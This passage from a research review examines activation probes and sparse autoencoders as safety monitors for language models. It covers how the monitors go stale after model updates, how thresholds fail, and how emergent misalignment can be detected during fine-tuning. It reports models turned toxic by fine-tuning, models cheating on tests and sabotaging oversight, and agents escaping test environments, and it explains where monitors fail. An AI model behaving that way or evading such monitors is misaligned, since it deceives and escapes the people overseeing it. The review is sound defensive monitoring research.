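| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
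| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark not used in the fitting, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

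These small changes occurred partly because safe and unsafe prompts were easier to separate in the successors. A new probe outperformed the old one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Comparing the old probe's results only with those on the base model would not show this gap.

### Why rotation costs so little

Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe requests form two bell curves of equal spread, with centres d spreads apart. Then

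AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the activations form two equally round clouds, and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the distance that the probe measures shrinks to d cos θ.

With d = 2, the AUC is 0.92. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces d to 1.73 and the AUC to 0.89, while a rotation of 60 degrees reduces d to 1 and the AUC to 0.76. So even if nothing offset the rotations that Tsatsos measured, they would lower a good probe's AUC by only a few hundredths.

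On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. One likely reason is that a probe ignores any change at right angles to its own direction. Suppose the averages for safe and unsafe prompts differ by 3 along the probe's direction, and fine-tuning adds a difference of 1.73 at right angles to it. The safety direction rotates by 30 degrees, but the old probe's scores don't change. A new probe would gain from the added difference only if other variation in that direction didn't obscure it. Tsatsos treats this explanation as exploratory because it rests on four distilled models and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

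The rotation also wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The angle of the safety direction poorly predicted how well a probe transferred, at least between 17 and 35 degrees. Much larger angles should matter more, as they did for the brain decoders that could no longer be repaired after rotating by about 90 degrees.

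All the distilled models came from a single recipe, and three of the four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Tsatsos also ran the chat models on prompts without their usual chat format. This kept the tokens identical across models, but a monitor in a real product would process formatted conversations.

### Harmful content and alarming words

A probe could transfer well because it detects alarming words, which every successor has to represent. To check this, Tsatsos fitted a classifier that used only short sequences of characters from the text. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, which is 0.15 to 0.20 lower than the probes' AUC, so the probes detect much more than the wording on these prompts.

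The result was weaker on OR-Bench, where the probes had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. Their AUC was 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, their advantage was only 0.03.

At the default threshold, a 50% predicted probability of "unsafe", the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions on their base models. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and on the distilled models that share rose to between 38% and 68%. The AUC hardly changed, meaning the probes still ranked the prompts about as well, so the scores of the benign prompts had probably risen along with those of the toxic ones. Someone who checked only the AUC before reusing the probes on the distilled models would have missed the extra false alarms.

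### Updates that make probes stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage from smaller updates. Duan started with two models that were already instruction-tuned, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then fitted linear probes for four concepts at six layers, froze the probes, and tested them after up to 12 kinds of update.

Some of the updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others used fine-tuning with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which trains LoRA's small corrections on top of a quantized model. The fine-tuning was for general instruction following, refusal, or removing personal information from text.

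Quantization lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, and never below 0.70. LoRA caused a drop of at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and QLoRA in 54%. With either method, about one probe in seven ended with an AUC below 0.70. Merging the LoRA corrections into the model's weights, rather than keeping them separate, made almost no difference.

The 2,520 cases come from far fewer independent experiments. Each update appears many times, with different concepts, layers and subsets of the probe's training data, and the merged models are numerically almost the same as the unmerged ones. The fine-tuning results are based on only four sets of corrections for each of two models. The contrast with quantization is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

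*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning harmed standard probes much more than quantization alone did. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusal lowered the probes' performance by 8.1 points. On this model, however, QLoRA did less damage than ordinary LoRA, so Duan's finding that QLoRA does the most damage may not be general. The paper also tested probes that describe each activation by its relation to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts. On Qwen2.5-3B, these probes lost less than 5 points on average in every setting.

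In Duan's experiments, the concepts had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Fitting new probes after the update recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate test, realignment without labels repaired all 111 stale probes. The AUC of the privacy probes, for example, had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

### Why some concepts are more fragile

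The four concepts differed greatly in how well their probes survived. The figures below cover all the updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection at 5% false alarms | Share of probes losing at least 0.05 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −13.8 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
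| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −1.7 points | 7.9% |

The name of the last probe is slightly misleading. Its labels come from XSTest and record whether a prompt is unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one, not whether the model refuses it. This probe, the most durable of Duan's, uses the same prompts as Tsatsos's probes, so the two studies conflict much less than they appear to. Tsatsos may therefore have chosen an unusually robust test.

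AUC exaggerates the differences between these concepts because it changes slowly near 1. Converting the median AUCs to separation (d) with the formula AUC = Φ(d / √2) suggests that the typical privacy probe lost about a third of its separation and the typical XSTest probe about 8%. The privacy loss is therefore about four times as large in separation, compared with 17 times as large in AUC. These estimates are rough because the scores may not follow bell curves, but the privacy probes still lost much more by this measure.

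Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to handle personal information differently, which probably accounts for some of this. But training a model to refuse only slightly degraded the XSTest probe, so retraining a related behaviour doesn't always make a probe stale. Duan also suggests that a fine detail, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, may be encoded along weak directions that fine-tuning easily shifts.

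Evidence from unrelated models suggests that how a probe is built affects how well it transfers. Alpman moved probes between six models from four families, using a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences, and found that directions with more variation matched better across models. Probes based on the difference between two averages also transferred better than probes fitted by logistic regression, which can put a lot of weight on directions with little variation. On XSTest, the difference-based probes had an AUC of 0.97 after the move, compared with 0.91 for the logistic regression probes. A developer who expects to reuse a probe might therefore prefer the difference-based kind, even if it is slightly less accurate on the original model.

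How well a probe moves also depends on whether it detects a property of the input or predicts what the model will do. After the move, the difference-of-averages probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUC on three tasks about the input. But when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, the AUC of the logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Models differ in when they give in to users, so the correct labels differ too. The same problem could arise between a base model and its chat version if a probe predicts a behaviour that the extra training changed.

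### Truth probes after training on false documents

Sometimes training is meant to change what a model represents as true. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that describe a hidden behaviour, such as self-promotion. As a side effect, the models became more likely to treat other invented things as real. After this training, the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3% to 53%.

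The researchers fitted linear probes for truth on the unmodified models, using unrelated factual statements, and then used them to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training on the documents. It fell only to 0.75 with grafting, in which the researchers train the base model on the documents and then add the resulting change in weights to the finished chat model.

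A drop like this may mean that the probe has become stale, or that it is correctly reading a model that now represents some fiction as true. In Qwen3-14B, direct training made the model's answers much more likely to treat made-up things as real, whereas the main change in the probes' scores was a decrease for real things. That mismatch suggests that the probes were at least partly stale. Fitting new truth probes on the altered model would help settle the question.

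A probe's AUC can stay almost the same even when the gap between its scores for two classes shrinks sharply. In Llama-3.3-70B, the old probes' AUC was 0.84 before direct training and 0.82 after, but the average gap between their scores for real and made-up things fell from 28.6 points to 11.1. A threshold chosen for the wider gap could easily fail on the narrower one. The AUC figures cover a slightly different comparison, which includes well-known fiction.

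### A stable AUC with half the detections

A model update that shifts a probe's scores can make the probe miss many more unsafe requests, even if the scores still separate safe from unsafe requests equally well. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe requests and 3 for unsafe ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the safe requests and 75% of the unsafe ones, and the AUC is 0.98. If an update lowers every score by 1, the same threshold flags only 37% of the unsafe requests, while the AUC stays at 0.98.

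| | Before the update | All scores fall by 1 | All scores rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe requests flagged | 75% | 37% | 95% |
| Safe requests flagged | 1% | 0.04% | 9% |

When the scores fall, the monitor misses more than half of the unsafe requests it used to catch, and the people running it might mistake the drop in alerts for an improvement. A rise in the scores is easier to notice because it causes false alarms.

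Another weakness of AUC for monitoring is that it averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor on a busy service can tolerate only a very low false-alarm rate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic therefore judged their probes mainly at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. They write that ordinary AUC isn't a reliable guide to performance at the low end of this range.

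A threshold can fail on the same model when the requests change. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Alpman set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in one data set, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest. It flagged 31% of these with probes moved from another model and 27% with probes fitted on the model itself, so moving the probes caused only a small part of the error. With a threshold set on safe XSTest prompts instead, false alarms stayed near 5%, and the moved probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for probes fitted on the model itself.

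### Dictionaries that still fit

Sparse autoencoders take much more computation to train than probes, so reusing them saves more. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested such reuse on Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained. The base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85%, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%.

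The share of prediction loss recovered makes the base and chat autoencoders look more alike than they are. It is measured against the loss with the activations removed, which was 10.37, compared with 1.70 when they were intact. The loss was 1.80 with the base autoencoder and 1.78 with the chat autoencoder, so both scores are near 99%. The gap is wider in the variance explained in the chat model's activations, which was 61% for the base autoencoder and 69% for the chat autoencoder. A rare safety concept could be part of that gap without noticeably affecting the predictions.

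These results exclude tokens with extremely large activations, mostly line breaks and the marker that begins a text. These tokens make up less than 1% of the total, but the autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructed them very badly. Training it on 5 million more tokens largely fixed this, while training an autoencoder from scratch took 800 million. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed more than usual.

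Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, extended the comparison to six pairs of base and chat models. The base autoencoders were 7% to 8% worse at reconstructing chat models' activations on conversations than base models' activations on ordinary text. Most of this loss came from the switch to conversations, and the change of model added only 2% to 3%. Qwen2.5 showed little loss, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data. If they are right, Tsatsos's three Qwen2.5 base models may have been easier cases than most.

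A dictionary can keep working while the features that represent a concept change. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens whose activations differed substantially between a base model and its chat version. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift, and think fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active rather than creating new ones.

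Researchers studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B by using the same dictionary to select two lists of 64 features, one from the base model's activations and one from the chat model's. Each list contained the features that responded most to harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Only five features appeared in both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%.

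A monitor that tracked the features chosen on the base model would therefore miss most of the features that control refusal in the chat model. Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts, since only the chat model's were in chat format. A change in the features behind refusal is also unsurprising, because chat training teaches the model to refuse. Tsatsos's probes instead detected harmful requests, which a base model would likely already distinguish from harmless ones.

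### How AI companies fit their probes

In their published work, AI companies mostly fit each probe to the model it will monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

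Anthropic has combined linear probes with separate classifier models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the two seem to pick up complementary signals, so together they work better than either alone. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both companies now deploy systems in which a probe screens requests first and a larger model examines the suspicious ones. The larger model could correct a stale probe's false alarms, but it would never see a harmful request that the probe let through.

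*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam, and trained on over a million labelled pieces of conversations between users and AI agents. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, the probe flagged 5.4% of those in the test data but 0.6% in a separate collection of coding sessions. The model and probe were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the conversations.

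Some of the conversations in the training data came from other models. Alfano and colleagues ran all the conversations through Beam to get its activations, and a developer could do the same with a new model without relabelling them. The developer would still have to process about 2 billion tokens, and the replies in the old conversations might not resemble the new model's own. The researchers say that transfer to other deployed systems remains an open question.

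These papers explain how to fit a probe to a particular model, but don't set out a policy for when that model changes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies refit their probes for every release, or what tests an old probe must pass before they reuse it.

### Cheap checks after an update

If the labelled prompts still exist, the simplest option is to run them through the new model and fit a new probe. Alpman considers that this takes few resources and is usually preferable to transfer, which is mainly useful when the original texts are private or gone. A few labels can be enough. On XSTest, a probe moved from another model was no better than a new one fitted on about four labelled prompts. Comparing the old probe with the new one also helps show whether the concept has moved or faded.

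Even without labelled harmful prompts, a developer can compare the probe's scores on ordinary traffic before and after the update. In the worked example where all scores fell by 1, resetting the threshold to flag 1% of safe requests again would lower it from 2.33 to 1.33 and restore detection to 75%. But this check can miss a drop in the unsafe scores alone. If their centre falls from 3 to 2 while the safe scores stay the same, the threshold remains at 2.33 and detection drops to 37%.

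Fifty harmful requests would be enough to catch that failure, because a fall in detection from 75% to 37% would be hard to miss even in a sample that small. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes more data, because a probe that flags 1% of harmless requests raises only about ten false alarms per thousand. Duan's larger test sets had about 150 prompts per class, so even a 5% false-alarm rate meant only seven or eight prompts, which makes the detection figures above rough.

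A developer with many probes can first test the ones an update is most likely to have damaged. Duan trained a model to predict which those are, using only information available before the update, such as its type and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the model's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the damaged ones than simpler methods did. Its advantage was small for language models not included in its training data. Duan recommends using the ranking to decide the order of testing, and still measuring the probes afterwards.

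Comparing activations directly can show that an update was too small to matter. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained from the same base models using only reinforcement learning. These models' activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Probes can still work when the similarity is lower, as they did on the distilled models, whose similarities were between 0.79 and 0.96.

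A probe can also become unreliable when training penalizes the model for triggering it, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

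## Emergent misalignment and whether a concentrated concept is easier to monitor

Fine-tuning can also give a model a broad tendency that its training data never showed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues trained chat models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code framed as teaching material. The effect is a good test case for monitoring because it appears within a short training run, and several teams have traced it to one or a few directions in the model's activations.

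### How bad habits spread

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The researchers also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers.

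How often misalignment appears depends on the data and the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Another language model rated 17% to 35% of their answers to eight open-ended questions as coherent but misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. All 12 became misaligned when trained on bad medical advice, but some of the test questions concerned people's safety, so part of that result may reflect the harmful advice they were trained to give rather than broader misalignment.

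The timing of misalignment also varies. In the insecure-code runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after the model had learned only 38.6% of the task. A model can reach a late stage of learning the task early in training. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared was step 8 of 40 in both runs.

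### A sudden turn in a rank-one adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to find the moment when misalignment sets in by making the fine-tuning as simple as possible. Wang and colleagues report that they produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and by training only a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. A 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent.

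A rank-one adapter leaves the weight matrix W as it is and learns two vectors, a and b. For an input x, the layer then computes

W x + s (a · x) b,

where s is a fixed scale. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add a multiple of b, so b is the one direction along which fine-tuning can change this layer's output. To see whether b turns suddenly, researchers can compare its movement just before and just after each training step t:

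c(t) = cos(b(t − 5) − b(t), b(t + 5) − b(t))

If b moves in a straight line, c is −1. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), it turns through a right angle and c is 0. If it goes back the way it came, c is 1.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition, with the turn and the misaligned behaviour appearing together. Rao and Gong's team tried to reproduce it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, saving the adapter every five steps. The model became misaligned, and c jumped near step 200, but the jump didn't line up with the misalignment scores. When they trained the same model on good advice and then on bad advice again, they saw repeated swings but no comparable jump.

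This is a weak test of the original claim because the jump comes from a rank-one adapter, whereas the scores Rao and colleagues compare it with come from a much larger one. Their more useful finding may be how easily such experiments can produce misleading results. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to fix the model, and further bad advice no longer misaligned it. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

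A sudden turn is therefore not yet a dependable warning sign. This experiment also used a rank-one adapter, which forces the change into one direction, so it can't show whether misalignment would concentrate without that constraint.

### One shared direction or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared direction in activations instead of weights. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model's activations made that model misaligned. Removing it from models that had become misaligned through different fine-tuning made them more aligned.

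One explanation is that a general tendency is easier to learn than a narrow one. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that general misalignment requires smaller weight changes than misalignment on one subject, and is a more stable solution. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that the general solution has a lower loss. Weight decay favoured the general algorithm in modular addition for a similar reason.

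In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the change in activations is when four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are fine-tuned. In each original model, they computed directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then tracked the average activation along these directions during fine-tuning. Across 48 runs, one combination of the seven directions explained 78.6% of the variation in how the models changed along them. In the full activation space, the leading direction explained 37% to 78% of the variation, depending on the model, and the leading five explained about 97% or more.

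In Llama and Gemma, however, harmless training on school mathematics moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far, so the main direction of change doesn't reflect misalignment alone.

Tests of individual features also suggest several routes to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to pick 126 features that had changed during fine-tuning and seemed relevant, then added each feature's direction to the activations of a well-behaved model. For 25 of the features, this made the model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for jailbreak attempts that ask for an "evil" assistant produced 62% misaligned answers, more than any of the fine-tuning did. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features produced megalomania, rigid views about gender and calls to mass action. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues,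 2026) compared 8 models and 13 data sets and found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently.

### Whether a feature rises before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested the top 1,000 by adding them to the original model. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

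They then trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the standard evaluation still gave a misalignment score of 0%. The evaluation showed misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

This comparison uses finished models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that the feature rises earlier within a training run. A model trained on 5% bad data might also never misbehave, which would make an alarm false. Another experiment gives some evidence that the feature can flag misalignment that the main evaluation misses. GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on that evaluation, but the feature was more active than in a model that didn't cheat, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

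Nghiem and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps during training and fitted a monitor that uses movement along the seven trait directions to predict what share of a model's answers will be misaligned. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%. In 24 runs on data sets not used to fit the monitor, the actual share rose above 6%. The alarm came before that point in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps.

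The best direct evidence on timing therefore suggests that the internal change and the misbehaviour usually appear together, at least at this resolution. Monitoring the internal change by running 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint still takes less work than generating and grading answers.

### When other safety concepts become readable

The features behind emergent misalignment seem to exist before the fine-tuning that activates them, as Vetter and colleagues conclude. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In these runs, fine-tuning may therefore lead the model to use a concept it already had rather than teach it a new one.

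Other concepts relevant to safety become readable early in pretraining. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fitted linear probes to 360 pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. The probes separated true from false statements, toxic from harmless ones, and three other pairs. Their accuracy rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated. One pair differed only in the capitalization of some letters, which a model can detect without any concept of trust, but the other four showed the same pattern. These results give little reason to think that a monitor must wait for pretraining to finish.

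Base models also have some ability to refuse. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B before any safety training and found that the models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. It then searched each model for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals alone. The models refused every harmful request when only this set, less than 1% of the neurons, was active in the MLP blocks, and refused none when only this set was switched off.

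The search optimized for both of these results, so they show that such a set exists but not that the intact model relies on it. A model with over 99% of its MLP neurons switched off may also be capable of little except refusing. Independent searches at the same checkpoint found different sets, which overlapped by only 26% (shared neurons as a proportion of all neurons in either set). That is far more than the 0.4% or so expected from random sets of this size, but a list of "refusal neurons" still partly reflects the search that produced it.

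Readability also depends on the model's size. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) built probes that detect when a model states something it has reason to believe is false. The probes worked better on larger models. This result doesn't directly show whether the concept sharpens during training or when it becomes readable, because a small model at the end of training isn't an early version of a large one.

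### What late localization could offer a monitor

Suppose a concept such as "this statement is false" is spread out early in training and ends up along one stable direction. A developer who waited until then might need fewer labelled examples to find the concept and less compute to monitor it. The same monitor might also keep working for longer, and the developer might be able to use the direction to change the model's behaviour. Each of these advantages depends on different conditions.

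The number of labels depends mainly on how clearly the concept stands out. Suppose the two classes differ by δ along one direction, and each of the activation's d numbers has independent noise of size σ. If a developer estimates the direction by subtracting one class average from the other, using n examples per class, the estimate's cosine with the true direction is roughly

δ / √(δ² + 2dσ²/n).

With d = 4,096 and δ = 10σ, about 80 examples per class give a cosine of 0.7. If the difference doubles to 20σ, about 20 are enough. A direction that lies along a single neuron is no easier to find, unless the developer knows to consider only single neurons. In real activations, noise is much larger in some directions than in others, but a stronger signal and a smaller search space still help.

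A probe for a broad concept can need many labels even in a fully trained model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 labelled transcripts, and their probes kept improving with more data. But Alpman needed only about four labelled prompts to fit an unsafe-request probe that matched one transferred from another model. None of these studies counted how many labels a probe needs at successive checkpoints, which would be the direct test.

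Localization can hardly reduce the compute a probe needs. Reading one direction in an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while running a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 8 billion, so reading a single neuron instead would save almost nothing. Labelling and calibration take more resources than running the probe. Nghiem and colleagues needed 48 fine-tuning runs and graded answers from 624 checkpoints to calibrate their monitors, even though most of the change lay along one direction.

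There is a better case that directions become steadier during training. Pythia's features rotate more slowly later in training, so a probe fitted late should last longer. But some directions are usable well before the end. Qian and colleagues took a direction for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers on a standard test rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction computed from the chat model itself. Steering can work when two directions match only roughly, so this doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same, but the final direction must still overlap substantially with the earlier one.

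None of this requires the concept to become more concentrated, and a concentrated concept can still move. Yu and colleagues followed their small refusal set through the safety training of Llama-3-8B. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints, so the set was changing faster at the end than at the start.

Being able to intervene on a concentrated concept is the advantage with the most experimental support. In Gemma 2 9B, turning down a single feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature for the assistant's role reduced them from 22.9% to 1.7%. Knowing where a concept is located can also help during training. Yu and colleagues confined safety training to the refusal set, which reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points more than ordinary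 safety training did and preserved more of the models' other abilities.

But waiting for a concept to settle might mean missing the best time to intervene. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, with ordinary text generation, safety interventions worked best when they began in the middle of pretraining. Concentrating a concept also makes a safeguard easier to remove for anyone with access to the weights, as the earlier experiments on the refusal direction showed.

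### Objections and replies

A concept doesn't have to settle into a few neurons before a monitor can use it, because probes can already read distributed concepts. Gurnee and colleagues could identify "social security" from three neurons that each responded to many other things. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers at once, and their best probes detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tests, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. Concentration into one direction could still help when labelled examples are scarce, since a probe with many parameters needs more of them. It also gives a developer a single vector to examine or remove.

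A concept may also localize too late for monitoring to prevent misalignment. In 16 of the 24 misaligned runs above, the alarm and the behaviour appeared at the same checkpoint. That is often good enough for a developer choosing which checkpoint to release, because the bad one can be thrown away. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early avoided misalignment from insecure code while keeping at least 90% of the task performance in five of seven cases. But a concept that becomes readable only when the behaviour starts gives very little protection if the model can do harm while it trains. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to recent incidents, some of them during training or evaluation, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked companies.

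A direction may be easy to read without driving the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature rose during fine-tuning and how much misalignment it caused when they added it. Turning down the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to restore good behaviour across the three subjects, so a feature's ability to cause misalignment didn't reliably predict whether turning it down would correct it.

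A monitor can rely on a mere correlate, but only if the correlation holds in the situations that matter. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi found a direction that separated a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUC of 1.000 but gave no warning of what the model was about to do. The direction never reached its alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe course of action.

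Monitoring a single direction also does not cover other routes to the same behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues compared several monitors on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from data sets not used for calibration.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main direction of change | 18.9% | 4.8% |
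| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Two Llama runs show why monitoring the main direction wasn't enough. They had moved equally far along it, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. The other six dimensions distinguished them. Monitoring several directions takes little extra work, and three were enough to match all seven in these tests, although the best three differed between models. The directions have to be relevant, since seven random ones missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor also had to combine them nonlinearly. A linear one missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones, so misalignment in these models depended on more than distance along one line.

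The choice of layer matters for the same reason. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge most in the late layers, so a monitor for refusal tracks harmfulness less reliably in those layers.

Finally, later training can move a concept after its location has settled, making a probe trained on the old location less reliable. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated monitors on LoRA runs, then tested them on full fine-tuning of the same models. The monitors kept an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold they missed about 21.5% of the dangerous checkpoints. On Qwen 2.5 14B, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on the larger model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

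Recalibration resolves the objection when the model starts out well behaved, as it did in those tests. When the model was already misaligned before the monitored training began, the original monitor failed, and recalibrating it did not make it as reliable as it was in those tests. A concept that settles late is therefore most useful to a developer who fits the monitor while the model is still trustworthy and recalibrates it after each substantial update. The alternative is to decide in advance where the concept should be and train the model to keep it there.

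## Training a network to keep a concept in a chosen place

A developer can choose before training starts where in the network a concept should be represented. One method adds terms to the loss that pull the concept's activations towards a chosen direction. Another controls which weights each training example can change. Researchers have mostly developed these methods to remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour, so most of the evidence about monitoring is indirect.

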